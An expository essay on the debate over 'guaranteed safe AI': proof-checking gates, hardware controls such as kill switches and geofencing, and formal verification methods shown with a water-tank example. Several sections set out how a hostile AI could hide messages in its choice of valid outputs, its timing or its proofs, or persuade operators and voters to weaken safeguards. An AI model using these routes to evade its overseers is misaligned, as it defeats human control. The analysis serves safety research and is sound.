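These figures are a strong case against exact simulation, but the supporters do not propose it. Ammann answers much of this part of the critique by pointing out that a model with bounds can do without complete starting data. A toxicologist can be confident that a dose is far too small to do harm without mapping anybody's cells. Omohundro adds that every engineering discipline simplifies the world until people can solve its problems. Semiconductor engineers, for example, follow design rules that give strong guarantees about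 how a chip will behave. For DNA synthesis, he would restrict machines to an approved list of sequences, which avoids modelling the body at all. All these simplifications depend on knowing which few quantities to control.

Dickson's misinformation example is harder to answer for that reason. Suppose the specification requires that a chatbot's answers never mislead anyone. A user might post an answer on social media, put it in a political speech or email it to a stranger anywhere in the world, so the modeller cannot say in advance whose minds to model, or even which parts of the world. A bound that covered everyone would have to hold for the most gullible reader in the worst circumstances, and hardly any answer would pass. It is also unclear what the specification should forbid, since a genuine photograph can mislead people who see it out of context.

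A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. Someone replied with a proposal to assume that nobody can manipulate a person with fewer than *N* bits of information, then let the AI system communicate one bit per use and limit the number of uses. This assumption is precise, but the person who proposed it acknowledged that nobody knows a good value for *N* and that the system might leak more information through its response time or energy use. A system limited to a few yes-or-no answers would also be a poor replacement for a chatbot.

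A commenter on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* described a problem with looser limits. Davidad has discussed specifying formal boundaries that an AI system must respect. The commenter thought this achievable but insufficient, because boundaries do not separate wanted mental influences from unwanted ones. A teacher and a swindler, for example, may both change someone's mind through conversation. The commenter expected that a system cautious enough to be safe under a range of specifications would either do nothing or keep the world locked into whichever path seemed least harmful. That lock-in would itself be a drastic effect, and people might not want it.

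### Conditions that nobody can finish listing

Dickson's examples mostly involve factors that people know about but cannot model, whereas Tom Dietterich's objection about open environments concerns factors that nobody has thought of. AI researchers have discussed a version of this difficulty since the 1970s. John McCarthy, a founder of the field, called it the qualification problem, meaning that the list of conditions under which an action works has no end.

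McCarthy's example was crossing a river in a rowing boat. The boat needs oars and rowlocks, which must be unbroken and must fit each other. It also must not leak, and however many conditions someone writes down, another person can think of one more. As a rule of logic, the list looks like this:

boat ∧ oars ∧ rowlocks ∧ no leak ∧ … → the person can cross.

McCarthy's remedy, circumscription, in effect replaces the unfinished part of the list with one condition, that nothing is abnormal. A program assumes this unless its facts imply otherwise, and withdraws its conclusion if it is later told that the boat leaks. People reason similarly when they get into a boat without inspecting every plank.

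This remedy weakens a safety proof. To be sound, the world model must also allow for the failure of conditions that nobody has listed. A modeller who allows for every such failure cannot prove any action safe. Assuming that nothing is abnormal lets useful actions pass, but the proof then depends on an assumption about everything people failed to consider, and nobody can quantify the chance that this assumption is false.

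Hatfield-Dodds made a similar point about biology in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, saying that reality is "not just complicated; it's also partially unknown". He says that about 40% of human RNA is still unknown, and that scientists recently discovered some that assembles itself into rectangles in the gut but have no clear idea what it does there. A model written before that discovery would have omitted this RNA. He concludes that adding a world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show the model matches the world closely enough. He would rather people spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing their worries and asking why each would or would not be a problem.

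Threat modelling also faces the qualification problem, because a list of threats can be incomplete. But the incompleteness is easier to remember, because a list of threats looks less finished than a proved risk of one in a million.

The problem is milder in the closed domains that Hatfield-Dodds mentions. Omohundro notes that proofs about the software are enough if an attacker can reach a machine only through its digital channels. If the attacker can also touch the machine, the proofs need a model of the physical device and of the kinds of attack it must survive. Somebody must also keep the domain closed, which becomes harder when the AI system inside it can persuade people or find unknown flaws.

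Hatfield-Dodds doubts that supporters can get much further. He called it "risible" to claim that sound over-approximations can avoid being vacuous, and said that plans for monitoring would be pointless if people really believed they had a guarantee. He also called the approach vaporware, though he said he would love to see a demonstration project and perhaps lose his bet. A commenter thought the vaporware charge was unfair because the 2024 paper was less than a year old and ARIA and others were funding projects that should test the approach.

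The mediation argument is about size, because it implies that many more factors can affect a specified variable. The capability argument is about difficulty and applies even to one short program. Dickson's figures on cells and brains concern both size and difficulty, as does the usefulness argument that a model can't be easy to build and still improve on existing tools. Dietterich's objection, the qualification problem and much of the misinformation example are about knowing what is relevant. Faster computers and AI systems that help write models could make size and difficulty more manageable. They could also find conditions that people have missed, but finding another condition does not show that the list of relevant conditions is complete.

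## The view that specifications should be chosen to need little of the world

Engineers who cannot model something well enough can sometimes design around it. Supporters of a third position would do this for AI by choosing specifications and output channels for which a proof does not require a model of human psychology, most of biology or the wider economy. This limits what the AI system can do, and much of the disagreement is about how severe the limits would be.

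### Checking proofs at a gate

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, proposed that a powerful AI system's output should take effect only after a small trusted program, the checker, has checked a proof that the output meets a specification. People write the specification. The AI system writes a program or a plan, together with the proof, but never writes the checker. The checker releases the output only if every step of the proof follows from the rules.

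The idea extends proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula introduced in the 1990s so that a computer could safely run a stranger's program. The recipient doesn't have to trust the author, because a program that breaks the rules cannot come with a valid proof that it obeys them. The proof checker can be very small; one for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, takes about 350 lines of Python. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) said the aim was to make harm physically impossible, since even a superintelligent adversary cannot break the laws of physics.

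How much of the world the gate must model depends on the specification. *Provably Safe AI* includes a toy case that requires no model of the world. Tegmark and Ziming Liu trained a small neural network to add binary numbers, used an automated tool to extract its method as Python code, and proved that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* describes another narrow case, an AI system that interacts only with a theorem prover and can only add proved facts to a library.

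For a plan that acts on the world, the checker can establish only that the plan is safe in the world model. The gate lets people apply a model to a system they distrust, but it does not improve the model. Older proposals to "box" an AI system limit the kinds of channel the system can use, while the gate in the 2024 paper accepts or rejects each output based on its proof. Developers can combine the two, and with a narrow channel the proof has to cover fewer effects.

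Tegmark and Omohundro give a logical basis for Omohundro's warning about systems without a safety proof. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that holds in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms, so if no safety proof exists, a violation must be possible. This argument works when the axioms fully describe a computer with finitely many states. When they describe a machine's surroundings incompletely, the lack of a proof shows only that the description allows a violation, which could be a spurious counterexample that cannot occur in reality. A gate that requires a proof will therefore block some harmless outputs, and it will block more of them if the model is rougher.

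### Hardware that enforces simple rules

Tegmark and Omohundro would build such checks into physical devices, which they call provable contracts. In their example, terrorists use AI to design a virus, order its DNA from a laboratory and spread it with drones. The design system, the chips it runs on, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require a separate proof before operating, so no device would need a model of the whole plot. The synthesiser, for instance, could accept only sequences on an approved list.

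Some of the rules they propose for AI chips are simpler still:

| Rule | How the chip enforces it | What the proof has to model |
|---|---|---|
| Geofencing | It runs only where its positioning module places it inside a permitted area | The chip, the module and the signals it receives |
| Expiry date | It stops running a program after a set date | The chip and its clock |
| Throttling | It needs a steady supply of cryptographic tokens | The chip and the token scheme |
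| Kill switch | The tokens expire quickly, so the issuer can stop the chip by withholding them | The chip, its clock and the token scheme |

None of these proofs requires a model of what the AI system is computing or what its answers will do. This makes the rules attractive but also limits them. A geofenced chip can stay in its building and still send a harmful program abroad. If tokens last an hour, the AI system can keep working for up to an hour after the issuer cuts it off, and somebody must first notice a reason to cut it off.

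*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* lists geofencing, kill switches and secure logins among the tasks that need no complex specification or world model. These tasks don't need a broad model, but a model of even a single chip may have to be very detailed. Tegmark and Omohundro cite an attack in which a manufacturer's chip contains a hidden capacitor. A rare instruction charges the capacitor a little at a time until it opens a back door. A model that describes the chip only as logic gates would omit the charge. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro listed formal models of hardware and attackers as work still to do, along with provably valid sensors and proofs that a device would detect every physically possible kind of tampering. A device could erase its secret keys when it detects tampering, but then anyone could disable it by tampering with it.

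Tegmark and Omohundro would also take some decisions away from people and have secure hardware check precise conditions instead, because an AI system might persuade, bribe or blackmail the small group that controls a nuclear weapon or a dangerous laboratory. People would still have to write and revise those conditions. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest "meta-contracts" to govern revisions, for instance by fixing a voting procedure. But an AI system that could sway the voters could get the rules changed without breaking any of them. How easily people can be persuaded would still matter, though less often.

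### Answers that convey at most one bit

A gate that passes every safe output lets the AI system choose among them, and the system can hide a message in its choice, which is called steganography. If a bridge design has ten details that don't affect safety, each with two options, the system can use them to send any of 1,024 messages to someone who knows the code.

As a remedy, Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes requiring a proof that the solution is unique as well as correct. The system can then only give the one right answer or decline to answer, so its choice conveys at most one bit. This holds even when the answer is long. The prime factors of a 600-digit number, listed in increasing order, may run to hundreds of digits, but the system does not choose any of those digits.

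The bits add up over repeated use. With two options each time, answering or declining, *N* responses allow 2ᴺ patterns, which is *N* bits. Ten responses can carry one of 1,024 messages, and 33 are enough to identify any living person. A service handling a million requests a day could send a million bits a day, or about 125,000 characters of ordinary text. An operator can tighten the limit by restricting refusals. If the operator discards any batch of 1,000 responses with more than ten refusals, fewer than 2⁷⁸ patterns remain possible, so a batch conveys less than 78 bits instead of 1,000.

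These figures assume that people can observe only whether the system answers or declines. If users can distinguish 60 delivery times, the system has 61 options, counting refusal, and each answer can convey almost six bits. Releasing answers on a fixed schedule would close that channel. People also should not read the proofs, because a true statement usually has many proofs and the system could convey information by choosing among them.

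The one-bit limit also covers only the information the AI system adds by choosing among valid answers. Someone who asks for the shortest recipe for a nerve agent and receives a provably correct and unique answer still has the recipe. To prevent this, the specification has to exclude dangerous answers, and the verifier needs enough chemistry and biology to recognise them. Requiring a unique answer addresses hidden messages but not the rest of the modelling problem.

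Few practical problems have only one solution. A developer can add a rule that leaves only one, such as choosing the cheapest safe bridge and breaking ties by the alphabetical order of the design files. The system then has to prove that no cheaper safe bridge exists, which may be far harder than proving that a particular bridge is safe.

Ammann therefore allows a weaker requirement, an upper bound on the entropy in the choice of solution. Entropy measures how much information a choice conveys on average. If the system picks option *i* with probability *pᵢ*, the entropy is

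*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*.

If at most *k* solutions can pass the gate, the system has at most *k* + 1 options, so *H* cannot exceed log₂(*k* + 1). This limit is one bit for one solution, as before, and about ten bits for a thousand. A design with a thousand yes-or-no details left open could carry a thousand bits in one answer, so the relaxation helps only if the specification fixes most of the details.

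Counting solutions is also safer than estimating the average information an answer conveys. Suppose a system submits the standard design 999 times in 1,000 and otherwise picks one of a million variants. Its answers convey only about 0.03 bits each on average. But when it picks a variant, the choice among the million conveys about twenty bits, and a hostile system may need to do this only once.

### People as a set of possible behaviours

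Many useful machines operate near people, so a specification cannot always leave people out. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* concedes that an interpretable and highly accurate model of human behaviour would amount to an artificial general intelligence. The paper suggests modelling people with nondeterminism instead. The modeller states a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier has to prove that the specification holds for every combination.

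A specification for a robot on a building site might require that it never be moving when it touches a person. The robot travels at two metres a second and can stop within one second. If people move at no more than *v* metres a second, the robot is safe as long as it starts to stop whenever someone comes within 2 + *v* metres. For people who walk at up to two metres a second, that distance is four metres, but the proof then doesn't cover a collision with a worker riding an electric scooter at seven metres a second. Setting *v* at 13 would cover even the fastest sprinters and give a distance of 15 metres. That may suit a large empty site, but on a site ten metres across the robot would never move while anyone was there.

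The guarantee is false if the set of behaviours the model allows is too narrow, and vacuous if it is too wide. For physical movement, a set can often avoid both problems, because physics limits how fast people move and how hard they can push. Nobody knows a comparable limit on what people can come to believe or agree to do, so it is hard to model the operator who is talked into disabling a safety system. If the model lets him do anything, silencing the AI system does not help, because he may still disable the safety system unprompted. Tighter limits rest on an assumption that a persuasive AI system could make false, because the operator's behaviour, unlike the appearance of a scooter on the site, may depend on what he is told.

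This is why supporters of the position strongly want to restrict what an AI system can tell people. When a commenter asked Ammann for a sound over-approximation of human psychology, the only reply was a proposal to assume that fewer than *N* bits cannot manipulate anyone. The proposer added that different periods would probably need separate limits, since a thousand hostile bits in a minute may do more harm than the same number spread over a year. Other proofs would have to show that the system did not alter people's minds physically, through drugs or disease.

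### Influence through approved outputs

Dalrymple thinks that, until researchers solve the much larger problem of giving AI systems human values, the most capable systems should influence people's minds only by achieving goals that people agreed on beforehand. This rule would allow an AI system to plan a solar farm that changes what its neighbours think about energy, but not to argue with those neighbours.

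A critic replied that this amounted to promising that a malicious superintelligence could manipulate people only indirectly. Dalrymple had already acknowledged one such route, in which the system hides harmful messages in irrelevant details of designs that it proves safe. He expected to reduce this risk to an acceptable level through training rather than uniqueness proofs. The training method, known as a GFlowNet, teaches a system to sample from many good solutions instead of always choosing the same one. The training would penalise needless complexity and any bias among equally complex designs. In 2024 he said he wanted to fund an experiment on this by the end of 2025, modelled on studies in which researchers deliberately train a model to misbehave in secret and then test whether a safety method works on it.

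The critic still objected that a system can manipulate people by leaving things out, which need not make its output more complex. Penalties of this kind would probably also remove helpful features that nobody had thought to ask for. And a successful experiment would show only that researchers had not yet found a way for the method to fail, which is weaker than a guarantee. This last objection is fair, since the proposal uses the word "guaranteed". A uniqueness proof would answer the objection about omissions, because it leaves the system nothing to omit, but such proofs are hardest to obtain for engineering designs.

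Dalrymple also answered the worry that a cautious system would lock the world into whichever path seemed least harmful. He would have the system bring about its goal while keeping everything else close to how it would have been had the goal come about anyway. Lock-in would then count heavily against a plan, because it fixes many facts that the goal does not require. He would also give the system goals with a time limit, as a precaution. The critic objected that a time limit gives up any guarantee about what happens afterwards, and that people want some facts beyond the goal to be fixed. The proposal also makes it harder to model little of the world, because the verifier needs a model of everything else, at least in outline, to measure how far a plan disturbs it.

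### How much useful work is left

Dalrymple accepts that the most likely failure is an AI system that does nothing, but he thinks people can specify some valuable and ambitious tasks without that result. His example is building robots that install solar panels without harming animals or irreversibly affecting existing structures, and that talk to people only through a highly structured script.

The example is a good one because almost everything in it is on or near a roof. The world model must include the robot, the building, the wiring and anyone standing below, but the script lets it leave out most of psychology. It still has to cover a bird's nest under the tiles and a beam that has rotted since the survey. Dalrymple acknowledges that such tasks may not be enough to end the period of acute risk from AI, which was the main purpose of his original plan. Choosing them makes the guarantee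 more believable but gives up that purpose for now.

Specifying a whole machine can be easier than specifying its parts. Nobody can write down exactly what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly in a camera image, but *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* points out that engineers can state what it means for the whole car to be safe. Narrow specifications are less reliable when they stand in for something broader. A measure that tracks harm well in ordinary conditions may stop doing so once a capable system optimises against it (Goodhart's law). "The robot never touches an animal" is a poor substitute for "the robot never harms an animal" if the robot can seal an animal's nest from outside.

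Advice is an even harder case. According to the 2024 paper, a robust specification that a chatbot never gives harmful advice would require a very detailed world model, because whether advice is harmful may depend on all sorts of facts about the world. A developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful. That would require modeling much less of the world, but the verifier would have to determine what the chatbot believes, which is difficult when people do not understand how the system works.

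Ammann leaves chatbots out for a similar reason, because she considers natural language too open for anyone to specify safety in it formally. Yet her *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* aims the approach at AI systems that may be unsafe to talk to because they can model and exploit human psychology. The commenter who raised psychology saw a tension here, and argued that the proposal was either not to build such systems, which its supporters should say plainly, or to use them only for tasks where people can prove that an answer is correct and unique. In the second case, the commenter wanted an estimate of the fraction of economically valuable work that those tasks make up.

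Ammann's post contains no such figure. She names electrical grids, supply chains, and research and development as good candidates, and says that the number of valuable domains scientists understand well enough is larger than people might think. Each application would be narrow, but one process for producing models and proofs could serve many of them. Omohundro went further in the comments, claiming that an AI system that accepts only formal problems and returns solutions with proofs could solve any problem people want solved just as well. This seems too strong, because a parent who wants help with a frightened child has no formal problem to submit. Dalrymple makes the more modest and more plausible claim that AI could transform economic growth without giving the public direct access to general-purpose chatbots, provided people agree on specifications and safeguards for particular uses.

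Commercial pressure works against that restraint. Hatfield-Dodds thinks AI systems confined to being tools are unstable and uncompetitive, and Omohundro agrees that turning a powerful tool into an agent is trivial. A proof about a gated system does not restrain an ungated one, so the world model has to allow for ungated systems as part of the surroundings. Tegmark and Omohundro would prevent this with a global standard under which powerful hardware runs only programs that come with a proof. The proof for each chip could then stay narrow, but only if every manufacturer of powerful chips complied.

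## When a factor can be left out without weakening the proof

Chip designers face a smaller version of the same problem, because a processor has too many parts for one proof to cover. Engineers leave most of the parts out, and computer scientists have proved theorems about when this is safe. Some theorems concern factors that don't affect whether the specification is met. Others let a modeller keep a factor but ignore its causes, by allowing it to take any value in a stated range.

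### Following the dependencies

Cone-of-influence reduction keeps a variable only if it can affect the specification. The modeller starts with the variables in the specification, adds every variable that directly affects one of them, and repeats this step for the added variables until there are no more to add. The modeller can then leave out every variable outside the final set, which is called the cone.

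Biere, Clarke and colleagues (1999), in *Verifying Safety Properties of a PowerPC Microprocessor Using Symbolic Model Checking*, define the cone for systems in which each variable *x* has a rule that computes its next value. Let dep(*x*) be the set of variables that appear in the rule. The cone *C* is the smallest set that contains the specification's own variables and, for every *x* in *C*, all of dep(*x*). If *M* is the full model and *M*′ is the model without the variables outside *C*, then

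*M* satisfies the specification ⇔ *M*′ satisfies the specification.

The reduction is exact, meaning that the property being checked holds in *M*′ if and only if it holds in *M*. No rule inside the cone depends on a variable outside it, so the variables inside change in the same way whatever the others do.

A three-digit binary counter shows how much the cone of influence depends on the property being checked. In the version given in Kofroň's university lecture *Abstractions and Symmetries*, the lowest digit flips at every step, the middle digit flips when the lowest is 1, and the highest flips when both of the others are 1. Checking a property of the lowest digit requires a model with two states. A property of the middle digit requires four states, and a property of the highest digit requires all eight.

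Leaving out the variables outside the cone can make the model far smaller. A system with 300 yes-or-no variables has 2³⁰⁰ states, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If only 20 of the variables are in the cone, the reduced model has 2²⁰ states, about a million, and a laptop can check them all.

The reduction usually removes less from real designs. Biere and colleagues tried it on five blocks of a PowerPC processor that Motorola was designing. One block had 265 latches, which are memory cells that hold one bit each. Two of its specifications needed 113 latches, and a third needed only 23. In another block, all four specifications needed 150 of the 209 latches. SMV, an established model checker, finished within an hour on only one of the 20 specifications, the one that needed 23 latches.

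The same rule applies to software that runs across many computers. According to *Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification* (2024), an engineer who studies one module closely can simplify the others, but has to keep every variable that the module depends on, every variable through which modules interact, and every update to those variables.

If every variable affects every other through some chain, the cone is the whole model and no variable can be left out. Greenblatt's objection about intermediate variables implies that most interesting specifications about the world have cones like this. Taken literally, this is correct, because the rule counts a variable however small its effect. For example, the Moon's gravity pulls on the water in a reservoir, so the Moon belongs to the cone of the water level.

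Computing a cone also requires a complete list of direct dependencies. A chip designer can read this list from the circuit diagram, but no equivalent diagram exists for a town. If a modeller forgets a dependency, the calculation still produces a cone, but one that is too small, without any sign that something is missing.

### Replacing causes with a range

A modeller can shrink the cone by cutting a dependency, which means replacing a variable's rule with a stated set of values, any of which it can take at each step. Anything that was in the cone only because it affected that variable can then be left out. For example, the modeller can leave out the Moon by letting the water level vary by an extra millimetre.

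Biere and colleagues checked individual blocks of a processor without modeling the rest of it. Each block's inputs come from the rest of the processor, so they allowed every combination of inputs at every step. The real processor supplies only some of those combinations, so if nothing bad happens when all of them are allowed, nothing bad happens in the real processor.

The general condition for a safe cut concerns single steps. Pair each state of the real system with one or more states of the model that describe it, and call these its partners. The pairing is a *simulation* if it meets three conditions:

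1. Every state in which the real system can start has a partner in which the model can start.
2. If the real system can move from *s* to *s*′, and *a* is a partner of *s*, then the model can move from *a* to some partner of *s*′.
3. If a real state violates the specification, so do all its partners.

Suppose the real system could reach a violation through the states *s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ. By condition 1, the model can start in a partner *a*₀ of *s*₀. By condition 2, it can move from *a*₀ to a partner *a*₁ of *s*₁, then to a partner *a*₂ of *s*₂, and so on up to *a*ₙ. Since *s*ₙ violates the specification, condition 3 implies that *a*ₙ does too, so the model can also reach a violation. Therefore, if the verifier proves that the model can never reach a violation, neither can the real system.

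*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* states a version of this condition in a footnote, in category-theory notation, and extends it to steps with random outcomes. In plain words, a modeller can let the real system take a step and then describe the result in the model's terms, or can describe the present state in those terms and let the model take the step. The abstraction is sound if the second method allows every description that the first could produce.

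The paper's definition of guaranteed safe AI requires a conservative over-approximation only "if feasible". If modellers cannot produce one, a system may still meet the definition, but the argument above does not apply to it.

Nobody can prove condition 2 about a physical system, because it refers to what the real system can do. It is still useful for identifying what engineers have to be right about. They have to be sure that every step the real system takes is one the model allows, but they don't have to predict the course of a whole day.

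### A water tank

Suppose a controller fills a town's water tank. The water starts 5 m deep and must stay below 10 m. Once a minute the controller checks the level, opens the inlet if the level is below 9.7 m, and otherwise closes it. An open inlet adds between 0.18 and 0.20 m a minute. The town can draw water at any time.

The water level never passes 9.9 m. If it is below 9.7 m, the inlet adds at most 0.20 m in the next minute, so the level stays below 9.9 m. If it is 9.7 m or more, the inlet closes and the level cannot rise. This argument holds however high demand is, so the model can leave out everything that makes people turn on their taps, including the weather, the time of day and the size of the population.

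The proof covers causes of demand that nobody has thought of. This partly answers the qualification problem, because an unlisted factor cannot spoil the proof if it acts only through a quantity that the model already leaves free. Factors that act in other ways could still spoil it. For example, rain might enter through a hole in the roof, or the inlet valve might jam open, which could fill the tank from 5 m to 10 m in 25 minutes. The proof assumes that neither happens and that the town never pumps water back.

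A range can also replace a detailed model of the depth sensor. If the sensor can read up to 0.1 m too low, the inlet may open at any level below 9.8 m. The water still stays below 10 m because the margin between 9.9 and 10 m covers the error. The modeller needs someone to vouch for the 0.1 m figure but does not need to describe the sensor's electronics.

"The tank never runs dry" concerns the same variable, but its proof needs a limit on demand, because a town that can draw any amount can empty the tank. A limit of 0.15 m a minute is enough. While the level is below 9.7 m, the inlet adds at least 0.18 m a minute and the town takes at most 0.15 m, so the level rises by at least 0.03 m a minute. With the inlet closed, a minute's draw leaves at least 9.55 m, so the level never falls below the 5 m at which it started.

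If the town can draw up to 0.5 m a minute, the proof fails. With the inlet at its weakest, the level can fall by 0.5 − 0.18 = 0.32 m a minute. At that rate, only 0.2 m is left after 15 minutes, and the tank empties during the 16th.

The modeller may know that heavy demand never lasts that long. Suppose draws exceed 0.15 m a minute in at most 5 minutes out of any 60, and never exceed 0.5 m a minute. While the inlet is open, the heavy minutes in an hour lower the level by at most 5 × 0.32 = 1.60 m, and the other 55 raise it by at least 55 × 0.03 = 1.65 m, so the level cannot drift down from hour to hour. The largest drop is 1.6 m, after five heavy minutes in a row, so a level that starts at 5 m never falls below 3.4 m. If the inlet is closed when heavy demand begins, one minute can take the level from 9.7 to 9.2 m before the inlet opens, which is still far above 3.4 m.

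The overflow proof requires no information about how much the town uses, while the other requires one fact about the pattern of its demand. Neither requires an explanation of why demand changes. Both sides in the dispute could accept this example, because an engineer designed the tank so that only two flows affect the level.

### Letting failed proofs choose the detail

The run that empties the tank in 16 minutes is a spurious counterexample if the town never draws heavily for that long. It also tells the modeller what to add, namely a limit on how long heavy demand can last. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2000), in *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*, turned this kind of repair into an automatic procedure:

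1. Build a coarse model that permits everything the full design can do.
2. Check the specification in the coarse model. If it holds, it also holds in the full design, and the work is finished.
3. If it fails, replay the counterexample in the full design. If the design can really behave that way, report the fault.
4. If it cannot, find the point at which the replay breaks down, split the coarse state responsible into finer ones, and return to step 2.

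One example is a traffic light that turns from red to green, then to yellow and back to red. A coarse model merges green and yellow into one state called "go". Because green leads to yellow, "go" can lead back to itself, so the model permits a light that never turns red again. The real light cannot do this, so the result is a false alarm, and splitting "go" into green and yellow removes it.

The procedure adds detail only where a failed proof requires it. An older method by Robert Kurshan, which Clarke and colleagues describe, starts with the components closest to the specification and lets all other variables take any value. When a counterexample is spurious, it restores some of the missing variables. Clarke and colleagues' method can also restore part of a variable. In one of their examples, two variables can each be 0, 1 or 2, giving nine combinations. The program and the specification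 test only whether the variables are equal, whether one is less than the other and whether the second is 2, so five groups of combinations are enough to start with.

Clarke and colleagues tried the procedure on a Fujitsu chip design with about 500 latches, which cone-of-influence reduction alone had not made small enough for their model checker. The procedure simplified 144 variables, went through three rounds of refinement and found a subtle error. It does not always find the smallest adequate model. They prove that finding the coarsest refinement that removes a given counterexample is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, and they accept a good refinement instead of the coarsest.

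For a finite design, this largely removes the need to guess in advance which details are relevant, because each failed proof shows what is missing. The process must end, since there are only finitely many ways to split the states. But step 3 only works if the full design is available to replay the counterexample in. For the tank, an engineer might instead look through ten years of demand records, find that no heavy draw lasted more than five minutes, and rule out the 16-minute run as spurious. The records are good evidence, but ruling out the run would be a mistake if a warehouse fire next year kept the hydrants open for hours.

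The engineer could instead fit a valve that limits the town to 0.15 m a minute. The proof would then rely on the valve rather than the town's habits, but the fire brigade would also get less water.

If the specification is "nobody falls ill from the water", the first counterexample in a coarse model that allows anything in the water is an outbreak caused by bacteria, so the modeller adds the chemistry of disinfection. The next might be lead from old pipes, which depends on how acidic the water is and how long it stands in them. Once the model includes the pipes, the next counterexample is a customer whose immune system is too weak for water that is safe for everyone else. Each counterexample is real for some towns or some people, so the modeller can't dismiss it and has to add more of the world to the model.

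Ranges help with part of this. A limit on lead at the tap lets the water company leave out the toxicology, provided the limit was set correctly. But if the model allows customers to have any medical condition, it will include someone whom almost any water could harm, and no treatment plant will pass. To avoid that, the modeller has to specify which conditions people can have and how much each person drinks. This specification does need models of the chemistry, the pipes and the people, as the critics would expect.

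### Dividing the system into parts

Biere and colleagues checked 20 PowerPC specifications with each block's inputs left completely free, and 12 failed. Four held for all time whatever the inputs, and the other four held for as many steps as the researchers tested. Some of the 12 failures may have been spurious, because the rest of the processor might never supply the inputs that caused them.

An engineer can rule out such inputs by assumption, for example by assuming that two signals are never on together. The engineer must then prove that the neighbouring block that sends the signals satisfies this assumption. Assumptions can also bring back factors that the modeller had removed. As Biere and colleagues point out, a constraint may mention variables outside the specification's cone, and the model then has to include them. In the tank example, demand was irrelevant to whether the tank runs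 dry, but it became relevant once somebody needed a limit on it.

*Assume-guarantee reasoning*, which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli introduced, organises proofs in this way. Each component comes with an assumption about what it receives and a guarantee about what it sends out, and the guarantee holds as long as the assumption does. Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, give a general mathematical account of how such contracts combine. In the simplest case, a component in state *s* sends out *v*(*s*), and when it receives input *i* it moves to state *u*(*s*, *i*). Let *φ* mean that a state is safe, *α* that an input meets the assumption, and *γ* that an output meets the guarantee. The component satisfies its contract if

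*φ*(*s*) and *α*(*i*) ⇒ *φ*(*u*(*s*, *i*)), and *φ*(*s*) ⇒ *γ*(*v*(*s*)).

In words, a safe state and an acceptable input lead to another safe state, and a safe state produces an acceptable output. For the tank, a safe state is a level between 5 and 9.9 m, and an acceptable input is a draw of at most 0.15 m a minute. Suppose the draw comes from a pumping station that takes at most 0.15 m a minute as long as the tank holds at least 3 m, but may take more below that level. The tank's safety then depends on how much the station draws, which depends in turn on the tank's level.

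The order of events keeps this argument from being circular. The tank starts at 5 m, so the station keeps to the limit in the first minute. The level is therefore at least 5 m when the second minute begins, and the same reasoning applies to each later minute. If the tank had started at 2 m, the station could have drawn too much in the first minute, and both components would still have satisfied their contracts. Biere and colleagues warn of this kind of danger and require every chain of assumptions to end in something that engineers have proved unconditionally.

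Capucci and Myers prove two rules that together let an engineer draw conclusions about a detailed system from coarse models of its parts. Under the first, a group of components satisfies an overall contract if each component satisfies its own contract and the connections between them are sound. The connections are sound if the components' guarantees imply the overall guarantee and, together with whatever is assumed about the outside world, also imply every component's assumption. The second rule carries a contract over from a coarse model to any detailed system that the model simulates.

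The rules also apply to systems with random steps and to systems that change continuously. For continuous systems, Capucci and Myers use Lyapunov functions, which measure how far a system is from rest and help engineers bound the effect of outside disturbances. So far, Capucci and Myers provide the algebra for such proofs and leave practical software to future work.

Once two parts are joined, the combined specification doesn't need to include the signal that passes between them. *Context-Aided Variable Elimination for Requirement Engineering* (Incer and Benveniste, 2023) presents algorithms that remove such variables by tightening or relaxing the formulas around them. If a pump keeps the pressure between 3 and 3.3 bar, and the inlet passes 0.06 m a minute for each bar, the inflow is between 0.18 and 0.198 m a minute. The tank's model can then give the inflow as between 0.18 and 0.20 m a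 minute and leave out pressure. Relaxing a guarantee like this is safe because the original guarantee implies the relaxed one. An assumption can safely be tightened instead.

Dividing a system into components makes each proof smaller, but some assumptions about the world outside the system remain. The tank relies on the pumping station, the station on its electricity supply, and the supply on the weather and on people whose behaviour no contract guarantees. Assume-guarantee reasoning is therefore most useful for systems that people have built from parts. It also identifies the assumptions that no component guarantees, so a critic who worries about human behaviour can examine those directly.

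### Properties that do not carry over

Every proof about the tank shows that some event never happens. Other kinds of property are affected differently when a model allows behavior that the real system cannot produce.

| Kind of property | Example | Does a proof in the larger model carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Never | The level never reaches 10 m | Yes |
| Always eventually | The light always turns red again | Yes, but spurious failures are common |
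| Can happen | Operators can always shut the system down | No |
| Probability | The pump fails on fewer than 6 days in 1,000 | Only if the model uses ranges of probabilities |
| Information flow | Nobody outside can learn the secret | Not in general |

"Can happen" properties do not reliably carry over from the simplified model to the real system, because the possibility may exist only in the model. Kofroň uses the traffic light again, this time merging red and yellow into "stop". Since yellow leads to red, "stop" can lead to "stop" in the merged model. The claim that red can lead straight to yellow is therefore true in that model, although the real light always goes from red to green. Cone-of-influence reduction avoids this problem because it preserves the behaviour of the remaining variables exactly.

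Many people want operators to be able to switch an AI system off. A model that allows operators to do anything will include a run in which they do so, even if the real switch is behind a locked door. Proving that they can switch it off requires a model that permits only what is really possible, which is the opposite of an over-approximation. Engineers can sometimes avoid this difficulty by restating the property. "Whenever somebody presses the switch, the system stops within a second" is a claim about every run, so a proof of it carries over to the real system, although it does not show that anybody can reach the switch.

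In a probabilistic model, the problem comes from merging cases that carry different risks. Suppose a new pump fails on 1 day in 1,000 and a worn pump on 10. A model that merges them and uses the average, 5.5 days in 1,000, meets a limit of 6 even though a worn pump exceeds it. If the model instead allows any rate from 1 to 10, the verifier must consider the worst one, and the proof correctly fails.

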